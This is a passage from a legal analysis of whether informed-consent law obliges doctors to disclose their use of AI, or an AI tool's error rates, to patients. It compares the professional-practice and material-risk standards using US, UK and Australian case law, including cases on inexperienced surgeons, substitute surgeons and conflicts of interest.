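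The FSMB's guidance comes closer to covering the error profile. The FSMB says doctors should tell patients "when and how AI is used in their care" and communicate "the capabilities and limitations of their tools". Doctors should also obtain consent before applying a tool, though the FSMB's stated reason is that the patient's data may go into it. The FSMB cannot discipline doctors, but its member boards can. The New Mexico Medical Board (2024) has a policy that "Patients must be informed when AI is used in their care", including about "limitations or uncertainty". A doctor who violates it risks a fine or the loss of their license.

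The UK's General Medical Council gives similar advice in softer language. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, the council says it is "important to discuss the use of innovative technologies with patients", along with the other options and "any uncertainties and limitations".

Radiologists use more AI devices than most specialists, but the advice for them is less specific. The AMA reports that the American College of Radiology wants AI models to be visible and understandable to outsiders, including patients. The college also wants patients to know when AI is their main point of contact, but that would not cover a radiologist who uses AI to help read a scan.

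### How advice could become custom

A patient's expert could cite any of these documents to support an opinion that a reasonable doctor would have mentioned AI. Courts generally treat professional guidance as evidence of the standard, but they are not bound by it. A document's date also matters, because a court should judge a doctor by the practice at the time of treatment.

Hospital policies could have the same effect. PICA, a US malpractice insurer, advises healthcare organizations to adopt written policies on AI disclosure and consent. If a hospital's policy requires surgeons to tell patients about AI, a surgeon who ignores it will have trouble arguing that no reasonable surgeon would have told the patient. One hospital's policy is weaker evidence against doctors elsewhere, because it may be stricter than ordinary practice. Some policies concern only data. Medical Protection, which defends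 UK doctors, advises them to seek consent before using AI tools that share personal data with a third party, and a patient could give that consent without learning that the tool would influence her treatment.

Statutes that require notices about AI could change doctors' disclosure habits faster than guidance does. A habit that begins in one state may also affect the standard in another. LSU Law Center's *Reasonable-Person Standard* argues that medical specialties have national standards, so what doctors disclose in material-risk states will eventually become the minimum everywhere. This is plausible, but it seems to happen slowly at best, since patients still won less often in professional-practice states in the verdicts that Studdert and colleagues analyzed.

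### Why a custom of notices would not reach error rates

If every clinic eventually told its patients that it uses AI, a doctor who said nothing would be departing from custom. But she could give the usual notice, leave out that the tool misses a quarter of cases in people like her patient, and still be following custom, because her colleagues would leave that out too.

The FSMB, the General Medical Council and the New Mexico board all want doctors to discuss the tool's limitations, which is more than a bare notice. But a doctor could arguably satisfy them by saying the tool can make mistakes and that she makes the final decision. None of them specifies a number, and doctors often lack reliable numbers for their own patients anyway. Wisconsin's parallel statute for physician assistants (Justia, *2023 Wisconsin Statutes & Annotations*, 2023) also exempts some detailed technical information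 from disclosure. A defendant could try to argue that sensitivity and specificity fall in that category.

A patient has the best chance of showing that her doctor should have disclosed the tool's error profile if the doctor knew that the tool performed badly for people like her. An expert might well testify that no reasonable doctor would withhold this information. But the same expert would probably also testify that no reasonable doctor would have relied on the tool, which supports an ordinary malpractice claim.

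### Applying the standard to each use of AI

The professional-practice standard almost certainly does not require disclosure of background software, such as a program that removes noise from an MRI scan. Even the AMA's disclosure policy is meant for systems that directly affect medical decisions and treatment recommendations.

When AI is one input among several, a doctor who does not mention it probably complies with the standard today. A surgeon who consults an AI risk score along with scans and an examination is close to the case Cohen describes. The FSMB's advice would cover the score and give a patient's claim some support, but the surgeon could easily find experts who support not disclosing it. But Cohen thinks that a doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks may give that patient a good basis for a consent claim.

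The claim is stronger when the doctor usually adopts the AI's recommendation. The textbook comparison fails here, and AMA and FSMB guidance clearly covers this use. In a state that follows *Natanson*, a jury could accept an expert's opinion that a reasonable doctor would have told the prostate patient about the AI. The patient would still probably lose, because nondisclosure still seems common. That could change within a few years. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) describes a group that will recommend rules for state boards, including rules on informed consent and AI disclosure.

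Professional bodies most widely support telling patients about AI when it makes the decision without a clinician. The AMA's policy says that patients who deal directly with AI should be told so at the start of the encounter, and the American College of Radiology takes a similar view. A clinic that let a patient believe a doctor had read her retinal images, when only software had, would struggle to find an expert to defend it. But she might have no informed consent claim in a state such as New York, because the test did not invade her body. She might instead be able to complain to the medical board, or sue for malpractice if the software missed her disease.

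## Does the material-risk standard require disclosure?

In the UK and about half of US states, courts judge a doctor's silence by whether a reasonable person in the patient's position would have thought the missing information significant, not by whether her colleagues would also have said nothing. A court can therefore find that a doctor should have mentioned AI even if no doctor yet does so. But the leading judgments define the duty mainly in terms of risk, and it isn't obvious that using AI is a risk.

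### How courts decide what is material

In December 1958, 19-year-old Jerry Canterbury developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. A neurosurgeon, William Spence, recommended a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralyzed from the waist down. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that about 1 percent of laminectomies lead to paralysis even without a fall. He thought it bad practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

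In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial after the trial judge had directed a verdict for the doctor. The court held that a risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding whether to have the treatment in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know it. The significance of a risk depends on how often the harm occurs and how serious it is, so even a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be material. The court set no minimum percentage. It left a jury to decide whether a 1 percent risk of paralysis was material, and said that a patient needs no medical expert on that point.

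In the British case, Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, gave birth to a son in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have large babies, and in 9 to 10 percent of their vaginal births the baby's shoulders get stuck, an emergency called shoulder dystocia. When this happens, the risk of damage to the nerves of the baby's arm is about 0.2 percent, and the risk that a trapped umbilical cord causes cerebral palsy or death is less than 0.1 percent. Montgomery's son suffered both nerve damage and cerebral palsy.

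Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not normally discuss shoulder dystocia because she thought most women who heard about it would ask for a cesarean section. The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test, treated the tiny risk of grave injury as the relevant one, and found for the health board. Montgomery won her final appeal in the UK Supreme Court in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). The judges held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

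The words about the particular patient go further than *Canterbury*, where the judges thought it unfair to make doctors guess what each patient would consider important. They reflect an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood. A surgeon, Christopher Rogers, offered to operate on it to improve its appearance and perhaps its sight. Whitaker questioned him at length about complications and asked whether something could cover her good eye during the operation. She did not ask whether surgery on one eye could damage the other, and Rogers did not tell her about this risk, which was about 1 in 14,000. After the operation, her good eye became inflamed and she went almost completely blind. The High Court of Australia held that Rogers should have warned her.

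| Case | Risk the doctor left out | Chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canterbury* (US) | Paralysis | About 1 in 100 | A jury should decide whether it was material |
| *Montgomery* (UK) | Shoulder dystocia | 9 to 10 in 100 | The doctor should have disclosed it |
| *Rogers* (Australia) | Blindness | About 1 in 14,000 | The doctor should have disclosed it |

Materiality in *Canterbury* and *Rogers* depended on more than probability multiplied by severity. The risk in *Canterbury* was 140 times as high as the risk in *Rogers*, so blindness would have to be 140 times as bad as paralysis for the two to matter equally. Whitaker's circumstances better explain the result in *Rogers*. She could have lived without the operation, she had only one good eye to lose, and her surgeon knew she was worried about it. The UK Supreme Court likewise thought that materiality depends on the size of the risk,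 the importance of the treatment's benefits to the patient, and the alternatives.

German law also sets no minimum probability for disclosure. *Informed consent in German medical law* (Buchner and Freye, 2022) reports that doctors may have to disclose a complication that occurs in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. The complication must be specific to the treatment and capable of seriously affecting the patient's life. A hospital therefore can't assume that an AI error is immaterial just because it is rare.

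### Is the use of AI itself material?

Disclosing the use of AI and disclosing the risk of error raise different legal questions. A doctor could tell a patient that AI was used without saying how often it errs, or say that there is a one in five chance that the diagnosis is wrong without mentioning AI.

On a narrow reading of the standard, the use of AI is immaterial unless it changes a risk. The D.C. Circuit listed the hazards of the treatment, the alternatives, and the likely results of no treatment as topics for disclosure, but not how the doctor arrived at her recommendation. Cohen thinks a court is unlikely to find the use of AI material, even under this standard, if AI is comparable to the other inputs to a doctor's reasoning, such as recent journal articles. Most US courts have taken a similarly narrow view of what doctors must reveal about their own experience.

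Günther (2024) makes the most detailed case for a broader reading in *Artificial Intelligence, Patient Autonomy and Informed Consent*, which compares the law in the UK and California. Günther argues that AI can add uncertainty to a patient's care, replace human expertise the patient expected, and serve goals the patient may not share. On this view, a reasonable patient might want to know about the AI even if nobody can say how it affects the risk.

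The argument from uncertainty relies on cases about new treatments. In *Mills v Oxford University Hospitals* (2019), an English court held that a surgeon who removed a brain tumor using a novel technique should have told the patient that the technique was not well established. Two California cases, *Clemens* and *Trantafello*, also support a duty to say that a procedure is experimental or innovative. According to Buchner and Freye, German doctors who propose a method not yet in general use must say that it may have unknown risks.

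Günther would treat AI in much the same way, because its outputs can be hard to connect to established medical knowledge and its accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another. The doctor would have to say that she was using AI and that this involved some uncertainty, but wouldn't have to quantify the uncertainty. Günther concedes that there are too few precedents to be confident that courts would agree.

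The comparison with a novel operation works well for a tool that a hospital has just installed and never tested on its own patients. It works less well for a tool with good trial evidence, such as the lung pathology system that improved pathologists' diagnoses in a randomized trial. The comparison therefore supports a duty to disclose the use of poorly tested AI, and this duty should lapse as evidence accumulates.

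The argument about expertise begins with *Jones v Royal Devon and Exeter NHS Foundation Trust* (2015). A woman had waited for a senior, highly regarded surgeon to operate on her spine, and learned only as she was going into the operating room that someone else would do it. The court held that she had not given informed consent, although she had dropped her claim that the other surgeon was unqualified. Günther reads the case as recognizing that patients care about a surgeon's level of expertise and not just the surgeon's name. In another English case, *C v Colchester Hospital University NHS Foundation Trust* (2018), a patient refused to join a trial in which a computer would randomly determine his treatment. The judge remarked that the patient "understandably" wanted a clinician to decide.

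In Günther's view, doctors must disclose their use of AI only if it replaces a substantial part of the expertise that the patient expected. A radiologist who reads a mammogram herself and uses AI as a second reader has not replaced any of that expertise. But if a less qualified clinician relies on software to do a specialist's job, the patient may wrongly believe that she is getting a specialist's judgment. This distinction seems sensible, though *Jones* concerned one human surgeon taking over from another, and the judge's remark in *C v Colchester* did not decide whether doctors must disclose AI.

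Suppose the developers of the AI in the prostate example designed it to recommend whichever treatment gave patients the most years of life. It might recommend surgery to a man who would accept a slightly shorter life to avoid incontinence. In *Montgomery*, Lady Hale criticized the obstetrician for something similar. She thought the doctor had withheld information because she considered vaginal delivery in some way morally preferable, which left the patient unable to choose for herself.

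But the doctor can restore the prostate patient's choice without mentioning AI. If she explains the risks of surgery and presents active surveillance as a reasonable alternative, he can decide how much continence matters to him. The AI's goals matter more if they lead her to omit an option. Günther gives the example of an AI scan that looks for a serious disease the patient might prefer not to know about. By the time the doctor discusses the result, the patient can no longer refuse the search.

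A later decision weakens this argument in the UK. Günther submitted the work in June 2023 and expected courts not to defer entirely to doctors about which alternatives are reasonable. Soon afterwards, the Supreme Court decided *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board*, in which the family of a man who died at home after being discharged from hospital argued that doctors should have offered him a drug such as ibuprofen. The court held that an alternative is reasonable or not according to the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would support the doctor's judgment. A doctor therefore doesn't have to offer care without AI if she thinks it is not a reasonable option and such a body agrees. *The Montgomery mistake* (Purshouse, 2026) describes *Montgomery* as the high point of a trend toward protecting patient autonomy that seemed to continue until very recently.

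### Is the error profile material?

How often the AI is wrong fits the language of risk better than the mere fact that a doctor used it. To show that a doctor should have disclosed a tool's error profile, a patient could argue that:

1. an AI error is a risk of the care that the doctor proposed;
2. the risk was likely or grave enough to matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position;
3. the doctor knew about the risk or should have known; and
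4. the risk was different from the one the patient would have faced without AI.

**Is an AI error a risk of the proposed care?** A man who has an unnecessary prostatectomy runs all of its risks, including incontinence and impotence, for no benefit. A defendant could argue that a mistaken recommendation is a different kind of problem from those risks, but *Plant v El-Amir* (2020), an English decision that Günther discusses, helps the man. The patient in that case hoped that an eye operation would allow her to read again, which was unlikely. The court held that she needed to know her chance of success insofar as it affected her willingness to run the risks of surgery. The chance that an operation is unnecessary affects a patient's willingness in the same way.

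*Montgomery* involved a tool with a known error. McLellan used ultrasound to estimate that the baby would weigh 3.9 kilograms, and she would have offered a cesarean section if the estimate had been above 4. She knew that such estimates can be off by 10 percent in either direction, so the true weight could easily have been above 4 kilograms. She said she ignored this because otherwise "you would be sectioning virtually all diabetics". The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. The UK Supreme Court decided the case on the risk of shoulder dystocia and did not rule on whether McLellan should have disclosed the margin of error, but the facts show how a measurement error can expose a patient to physical risk.

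This premise is harder to apply when the AI misses a disease, because the doctor then proposes no treatment. As Hall reported, most US courts handle a failure to treat as ordinary malpractice. The duty to disclose is broader in the UK, where it covers decisions not to treat and the choice between tests. In *Birch v University College London Hospital* (2008), the court held that doctors who gave a patient a catheter angiogram, an invasive test, should have discussed the option of an MRI scan with her.

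Whether the risk is large or grave enough to require disclosure depends on whether the doctor is speaking to the patient before or after screening. In the earlier screening example, the tool gave false alarms to 792 of 10,000 people and missed 10 who had the disease. Before screening, a patient therefore has roughly an 8 percent chance of a false alarm, which is close to the risk in *Montgomery*, and a 0.1 percent chance of a missed disease, which is still 14 times the risk in *Rogers*. Once the tool has flagged her, the chance that she is healthy is about 90 percent. A reasonable person would surely want to know this before having surgery based on the alarm alone.

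The hospital could reply that most AI errors do no lasting harm, since a radiologist may dismiss a false alarm or a second scan may clear the patient. The Scottish courts reasoned similarly when they counted only the babies who would be gravely injured. The Supreme Court's decision suggests that an intermediate event can be material in its own right, at least if it is as dangerous and frightening as shoulder dystocia. A false alarm that leads to another scan probably doesn't qualify, but one that leads to the removal of a healthy organ does.

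The weakest part of the patient's case is often showing that the doctor knew or should have known about the risk. *Informed Consent: Who knows what's best?* (Upadhyay and Holme, 2026) explains how the English Court of Appeal divided the *Montgomery* test into two stages in *Duce v Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust* (2018). Medical experts address which risks the doctor knew or should have known about, and the court then decides whether those risks were material. Mrs. Duce, who had chronic pain after a hysterectomy in 2008, lost because gynecologists at the time did not understand the risk well enough to have a duty to warn of it.

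Professional practice still matters under the material-risk standard. If radiologists don't usually look up a tool's error rate, an expert may say that a reasonable radiologist wouldn't have known it. Günther expects doctors will often be unable to identify or quantify the specific risks of AI.

Ignorance isn't always a defense, though. In *Webster v Burton Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2017), a pregnant woman had a rare combination of conditions, and a few small studies suggested that delaying labor was dangerous in such cases. Her doctor had not informed himself about the studies. The Court of Appeal held that he should have told her that there was "emerging but recent and incomplete material" showing an increased risk. By analogy, a doctor who relies heavily on an AI tool should probably read the published validation studies. If they are small or involve patients unlike hers, she can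 tell her patient.

Under *Canterbury*, doctors don't have to warn of dangers that people of average sophistication already know about, such as the risk of infection after surgery. Most people probably know that AI makes mistakes, so a general warning to that effect may be legally unnecessary. But few patients would know that a particular tool misses a quarter of cancers in people like them.

**Does the risk differ from the risk without AI?** In the earlier example, doctors missed fewer cases with the AI than without it. A patient who heard only about the AI's misses might refuse it and end up worse off. Cohen raises a similar problem about bias. If only hospitals that use an algorithm have to disclose its bias, a hospital without one could treat some groups even less fairly without having to disclose it. Such a disclosure rule might discourage hospitals from adopting tools that improve care.

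The patient doesn't need this premise to show that the chance of error is material. To decide whether to have surgery, he needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be wrong, regardless of who or what made it. The comparison with care without AI matters if he is deciding whether to ask for a human reading instead. A doctor may therefore have to explain that an AI-assisted diagnosis is uncertain even if the AI has made it more accurate. She might be able to do so without mentioning the AI. The British Medical Association's 2025 guidance, which Upadhyay and Holme summarize, already advises doctors to tell patients about the uncertainties of a diagnosis and the reasons for their recommendations.

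Even if all four premises hold, the doctor probably doesn't have to tell the patient the tool's sensitivity and specificity. The judges in *Montgomery* warned against bombarding patients with technical information. In *Ollosson v Lee* (2019), which concerned lasting pain after a vasectomy, it was enough that the patient had heard of a small risk of long-term pain, from mild to severe. Günther infers that doctors need not explain the specific risks of AI separately or in technical detail.

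### Does the doctor have good reason to trust the tool?

Cohen considers another way to decide when doctors should disclose their use of AI. A reasonable patient would want to know if a doctor chose treatments by consulting astrology or a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that gives random answers to questions. But an AI system isn't necessarily similar just because nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody thinks they had to tell their patients that.

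Cohen argues that the cases differ because the doctor has good reason to believe that aspirin works but not that astrology does. Cohen calls such a reason an epistemic warrant. The doctor doesn't need to have checked the evidence herself, because most doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and reasonably rely on the FDA's approval. By this test, a doctor would have to disclose her reliance on AI unless she had similar assurance, such as a regulator's review of the tool or good trials supporting it.

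The test has the advantage of not penalizing a tool for being hard to explain, but Cohen sees two weaknesses. Actual patients may not draw the line where the test does. And if the aim is to make developers prove that their tools work, lawmakers could require that directly instead of relying on what doctors tell patients.

FDA approval gives a doctor good reason to prescribe a drug, but she must still warn patients about its serious side effects. In *Kennedy v Frankel* (2019), an English court found a doctor in breach for failing to warn about a drug's side effects. Similarly, a regulator's review of an AI tool may justify using it without excusing a doctor who says nothing about a serious, known chance of error. The epistemic-warrant test helps decide whether a doctor must mention that she used AI, but not whether the tool's error profile is material.

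A trial may give a doctor good reason to trust a tool for most patients but not for the one she is treating. If she has no good reason to trust it at all, telling the patient about it doesn't make it sensible to use.

### Is the reasonable patient a real patient?

Whether patients' views of what is material would match Cohen's test depends partly on what "reasonable patient" means. If the standard is empirical, researchers could find out what is material by asking patients. Cohen suggests giving people descriptions of a medical decision, only some of which mention AI, and measuring whether the mention changes how many accept the recommendation. If the standard is normative, a court must decide what a patient ought to care about, which a survey can't settle.

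The choice between the empirical and normative views can change the outcome. Suppose an AI system recommends the right treatment more often than doctors do, but most patients would want a second opinion if they knew AI was used. On the empirical view, the use of AI is material. On the normative view, a judge might say it is not, because a reasonable person cares about getting the right treatment and has no reason to object to a more accurate method.

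The normative view can also require more disclosure. Most patients may not think to ask whether a tool's developers tested it on people like them. A survey might therefore find little interest in the question, but a court could still hold that a reasonable person would want to know.

Cohen describes a further problem with the empirical view. Patients' attitudes to AI depend on how common they think it is, and that depends partly on whether doctors have to disclose it. A survey today might find that AI is material because patients find it strange, while one ten years later might find the opposite because they have grown used to it. It is also unclear whom to survey, since cancer patients may have different concerns from heart patients.

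Courts seem to mix the two views. The D.C. Circuit wrote that a doctor can sense how "the average, reasonable patient" would react, which combines an empirical word, "average," with a normative one, "reasonable." The court also limited the normative view by refusing to let a doctor stay silent merely because the truth might lead the patient to decline treatment the doctor thought necessary. A court therefore can't define a reasonable patient as someone who takes good medical advice. It would be hard to justify ignoring a widespread preference for human judgment in a life-changing decision, even if the AI is more accurate.

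A patient's unusual objection to AI may not be enough to require disclosure. Cohen imagines a man who refuses to trust AI with his cancer treatment because his brother died in an accident involving AI on an assembly line. Under *Canterbury*, he would probably lose, because most reasonable people don't share his history. In the UK, he could argue that his doctor knew how strongly he felt. But *Montgomery* covers information about risks and alternatives, so he might still have to connect his objection to a risk or alternative.

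### From background software to automatic decisions

A doctor almost certainly doesn't have to mention software that removes noise from an MRI scan. Any risk that it hides a tumor is probably tiny and unknown to her. A reasonable patient would also have little use for the information, since the scanner may not work without the software.

The use of AI is probably immaterial when it is one input among several and the doctor forms her own view. But she may have to disclose its output. If a surgical risk score puts a patient's chance of a serious complication at 10 percent, and the surgeon believes it, that risk is likely to be material wherever the number came from. If she knows that the score tends to understate the risk for patients like him, she should disclose that too.

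The prostate patient, whose doctor usually adopts the AI's recommendation, has a better claim under the material-risk standard than under the professional-practice standard. Surgery could leave him incontinent and active surveillance is a real alternative, so the chance that the recommendation is wrong would matter to most people in his position. In a state that follows *Canterbury*, he could ask a jury to find this chance material without expert testimony on materiality. He would still need evidence of how often the AI was wrong and evidence that his doctor should have known this. The case for telling him that AI was used is weaker, unless the tool is poorly tested or has replaced a judgment he thought his doctor was making. Cohen, however, doubts that the two standards would often lead to different results.

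Disclosure is easiest to defend when the AI decides alone. If no clinician will look at a patient's retinal images, she may assume that an eye specialist is involved, and she could see one instead. Günther uses the same retinal screening system, IDx-DR, as an example of software that lets less qualified staff take over an expert's task. The reasoning in *Birch* suggests that a UK clinic should tell the patient about the option of seeing a specialist if it is a reasonable alternative. Many US courts would be less receptive, because the screening is not a treatment and the main danger is missing a disease.

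### Patients for whom the tool works less well

The material-risk standard refers to a reasonable person "in the patient's position". A patient in a group for which a tool misses 25 percent of cases therefore needs to know that figure, not just the overall miss rate of 10 percent.

Cohen gives the example of a system that recommends breast cancer treatment based on mammograms. If its developers trained it on too few African-American women, whose breast density tends to differ from that of white women, its advice to them may be worse. Not using the system for these patients might still leave them with worse care, and often nobody knows how well it performs for them. Cohen therefore suggests that doctors might tell them about the gap in the training data and ask whether they want to go ahead. He compares this to offering a dying patient a drug that has worked only against a different kind of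 cancer.

*Webster* supports this approach, at least in the UK, because the doctor in that case had to pass on evidence even though it was limited and incomplete. A doctor could similarly say that the tool has done well in studies but that few participants were like her patient. She can say this truthfully without a reliable error rate for such patients. However, *Duce* suggests that she has no duty to warn of a problem she has no reason to suspect.

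A doctor who knows that the tool does worse than a radiologist for this group should normally have a radiologist read the scan. When no radiologist is available for several weeks, as sometimes happens, the patient has to choose between accepting an immediate result that is more likely to miss a cancer and waiting for a better reading, which may be unsafe. She can't make that choice unless the doctor tells her about the AI and its errors.

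## Do the rules on substitute, inexperienced and conflicted doctors extend to AI?

A patient may want to know who is making decisions about her care as well as what could go wrong. Courts have had few chances to decide whether this interest extends to AI. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that there was "limited case law" and that current doctrine does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases.

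*Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026), a blog post, lists pending lawsuits against the health insurers Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana. The plaintiffs allege that these insurers used AI to reject coverage requests in bulk, without a person properly reviewing each one. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that a doctor should have mentioned AI before treating them, so a win would do little to change the law of informed consent.

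A patient who sues her doctor for not mentioning AI can instead argue from cases about human doctors. Cohen looks at US cases in which the doctor was inexperienced, let someone else operate, or had a financial interest in the treatment. These patients complained about the person treating them, so their cases are closer to the prostate patient's than cases about undisclosed complications are.

### Inexperienced doctors

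Donna Johnson had a CT scan for headaches, and it showed an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, at the back of her brain. Richard Kokemoor, a neurosurgeon in Wisconsin, recommended an operation to clip it. By her account, she asked how often he had done this surgery and he said "dozens" of times. In fact he had operated on aneurysms in that location only twice, and never on a large one like hers. He successfully clipped the aneurysm in October 1990, but the surgery left Johnson unable to walk or control her bladder and bowels.

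Kokemoor had told her that the risk of death or serious impairment was 2 percent. He testified that he also told her the location of her aneurysm made the risk higher, though he couldn't say by how much. The jury heard several other estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Risk of death or serious impairment |
|---|---|
| Kokemoor, speaking to Johnson | 2% |
| Kokemoor's expert witnesses | 5–10% |
| Results of one of the world's best aneurysm surgeons | 10.7% |
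| Articles Kokemoor read before the operation | About 15% |
| Johnson's experts, for a surgeon with his experience | 20–30% |

In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let stand a jury's finding that a surgeon, Kokemoor, had not adequately informed his patient, Johnson. The court held that jurors could properly hear about his inexperience, other surgeons' better results, and the option of going to a better-equipped center such as the Mayo Clinic, 90 miles away. Kokemoor had argued that doctors must disclose only the complications inherent in an operation. The court replied that if an operation had a 10 percent risk of paralysis or death in general but a 40 percent risk with an inexperienced surgeon, it would make no sense to require disclosure of only the 10 percent.

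The same reasoning applies well to an AI tool that misses 10 percent of cases overall but 25 percent in the patient's own group. It also supports comparing the risks of different pathways, because the court treated surgeons with substantially different success rates as alternative treatments. If doctors miss fewer cancers with a tool than without it, a doctor who works without it may therefore have more to disclose than one who uses it.

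The Supreme Court of Wisconsin cautioned that doctors will not always have to give comparative statistics. Johnson had unusually strong evidence that the choice of surgeon affected her risk, and few patients could produce similar evidence about an AI tool. The decision also rested on the reasonable-patient test that Wisconsin's legislature replaced in 2013, so it may no longer be reliable precedent even there.

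Pennsylvania's highest court took the opposite view on a surgeon's experience. Cloma Duttry, who had cancer of the esophagus, said her surgeon told her he performed the operation she needed about once a month. She wanted to show the jury that he had performed it only nine times in five years. Three days after her operation, the surgical site began to leak. It later ruptured, and she said the complications permanently damaged her lungs.

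In *Duttry v. Patterson* (2001), a majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a surgeon's experience is irrelevant to informed consent. The court asked what a reasonable patient would consider significant, much as Wisconsin did, but limited the question to facts about the operation itself. A patient who wants to know about AI could therefore lose under the material-risk standard without the court considering whether reasonable patients care about it.

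Most courts agree with Pennsylvania. Cohen, drawing on the legal scholar Nadia Sawicki, cites decisions from nine states, including Pennsylvania, New York and Texas. A few courts still side with Johnson. In 2018 the Iowa Supreme Court held that a jury could find it material that a doctor had no experience or specific training in a complicated heart procedure.

The comparison with AI is strongest when software supplies expertise that the doctor lacks, such as when a primary care office uses IDx-DR to screen for eye disease. Cohen suggests that one could see such a doctor as unqualified without the AI, though only "if one squints hard enough". Kokemoor's inexperience mattered because it increased Johnson's risk, but a well-tested screening program may bring the patient's risk close to what it would be with a specialist.

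A doctor can also be inexperienced with the AI itself. In *DeGennaro v. Tandon* (2005), a dentist injured a patient while using unfamiliar equipment in an office that was not ready for business. A Connecticut appeal court held that a reasonable patient would have considered these facts material. A doctor using a newly installed AI tool is in a similar position. But in 2006 Connecticut's highest court joined the majority of courts, which generally don't require doctors to disclose their experience, so *DeGennaro* may not help many patients.

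### Substitute doctors

Courts have been more willing to help patients whose chosen doctor let someone else operate. Lawyers call this ghost surgery, which *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (Lundmark, 1996) defines as surgery by a surgeon the patient has not consented to.

Thomas Perna needed an operation to remove kidney stones in 1977. He said he asked for Dr. Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, and he signed a consent form that listed Pirozzi and unnamed "assistants". Pirozzi was off duty on the day of the operation, and two other members of his medical group performed it. The group shared its patients and usually decided just before an operation who would perform it, but nothing indicated that Perna knew this. He learned who had operated only when complications sent him back to the hospital.

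In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial. It held that Pirozzi's two colleagues committed battery if they operated without Perna's consent, however skillful they were. The claim against Pirozzi was that he had breached his duty to perform the operation himself. Perna did not need to show that anyone had hidden a risk or that he would have refused the surgery. A jury could also compensate him for the distress of finding out that a stranger had operated.

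Later courts have followed *Perna*. The New Jersey Superior Court confirmed in *Monturi v. Englewood Hospital* (1991) that ghost surgery is battery even if the surgeon bears no malice. In 1996, a Pennsylvania court allowed a battery claim against surgeons who had swapped places for only the first part of a back operation. A change of assistant may matter less. In *Starozytnyk v. Reich*, a patient agreed to a spinal fusion, mistakenly believing that a particular vascular surgeon would assist. The patient had no proof that the change caused any injury, and the trial judge ruled for the operating surgeon.

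An Oklahoma case arose from a hysterectomy that a gynecologist, Mary Kirk, performed on Dana Hurley in 2010. Kirk's assistant, Art Bowen, was a surgical technician and licensed practical nurse, not a doctor. Bowen cut and sealed tissue on the right side of the uterus, and Kirk did the same on the left. One of them perforated Hurley's ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder. The consent form let Kirk choose her assistants, but nobody had filled in the section for people who would perform "significant surgical task(s)".

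In *Hurley v. Kirk* (2017), the Oklahoma Supreme Court unanimously held that a doctor must tell the patient who will perform significant portions of a procedure. The court left it to a jury to decide how large Bowen's role was and whether an undisclosed increase in risk had caused the injury.

These cases are most relevant to AI when a doctor automatically adopts its output. Cohen imagines a patient who goes to Dr. House, a renowned diagnostician, and isn't told that a junior colleague made the diagnosis. Cohen thinks the patient might have a consent claim in a state that doesn't limit such claims to surgery. If House had instead approved whatever an AI program proposed, the patient would also have missed the judgment he came for.

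Cohen worries that this example seems wrong only because we suspect malpractice. To test this, he imagines a urologist who meets the normal standard of care in diagnosing breast cancer but doesn't warn the patient that it is outside his specialty. Cohen is not sure that the sense of wrongdoing disappears.

The prostate patient still couldn't use the battery claim that helped Perna, because the AI never touched him. Like Hurley, he would have to connect the nondisclosure to his injury. Patients also have a stronger expectation that a particular surgeon will operate than that a doctor will advise them without help. Many patients never choose, or even meet, the radiologist who reads their scan.

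Oklahoma may be one of the more promising states for such a claim. Its law defines treatment to include noninvasive care, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court says that doctors must describe what they plan to do and give patients information that bears on whether to go ahead with it. That information could include the source of a recommendation.

But even if a court accepted the comparison with ghost surgery, a hospital might only have to give patients a brief notice. The Supreme Court of New Jersey said that a group practice can explain in advance that any of its members may operate. A hospital could similarly tell patients that software may read their scans, without saying how often the software is wrong.

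### Doctors with a conflict of interest

John Moore had his spleen removed as part of his leukemia treatment. He alleged that his doctor had not told him about plans to use his cells in potentially lucrative research. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected his claim that the defendants had taken his property, but let him sue over the nondisclosure. It held that a doctor must disclose any personal interest, whether in research or money, that is unrelated to the patient's health and may affect the doctor's judgment. It reasoned that a doctor with such an interest might be tempted to order a procedure that is useful to science but does little for the patient.

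Some courts have applied similar reasoning to payments that influence doctors. In 1997 a Minnesota appeal court described a doctor's failure to disclose a kickback scheme as a classic informed consent issue. Other patients sued over managed care, where health plans gave doctors financial reasons to limit treatment. LSU Law's *Financial Conflicts of Interest* warns that incentives to deny necessary care can leave a doctor in an indefensible position if the patient is injured. But Cohen thinks these claims never fully developed, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania expressly declined to follow *Moore*.

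If a doctor owns shares in the company that makes an AI tool, or earns a bonus for following its advice, *Moore* applies directly, because the doctor has an ordinary financial interest.

The comparison is less direct when a hospital buys a tool to save money. Cohen imagines a hospital that adopts an AI system because the savings seem to justify slightly worse care. Suppose the prostate patient's hospital adopted its tool for this reason, and the tool tends to recommend whichever treatment costs the hospital less. He would surely want to know this when deciding whether to follow his doctor's advice. But the financial interest is the hospital's, and his doctor may know nothing about how the hospital chose the tool or what the developers designed it to do.

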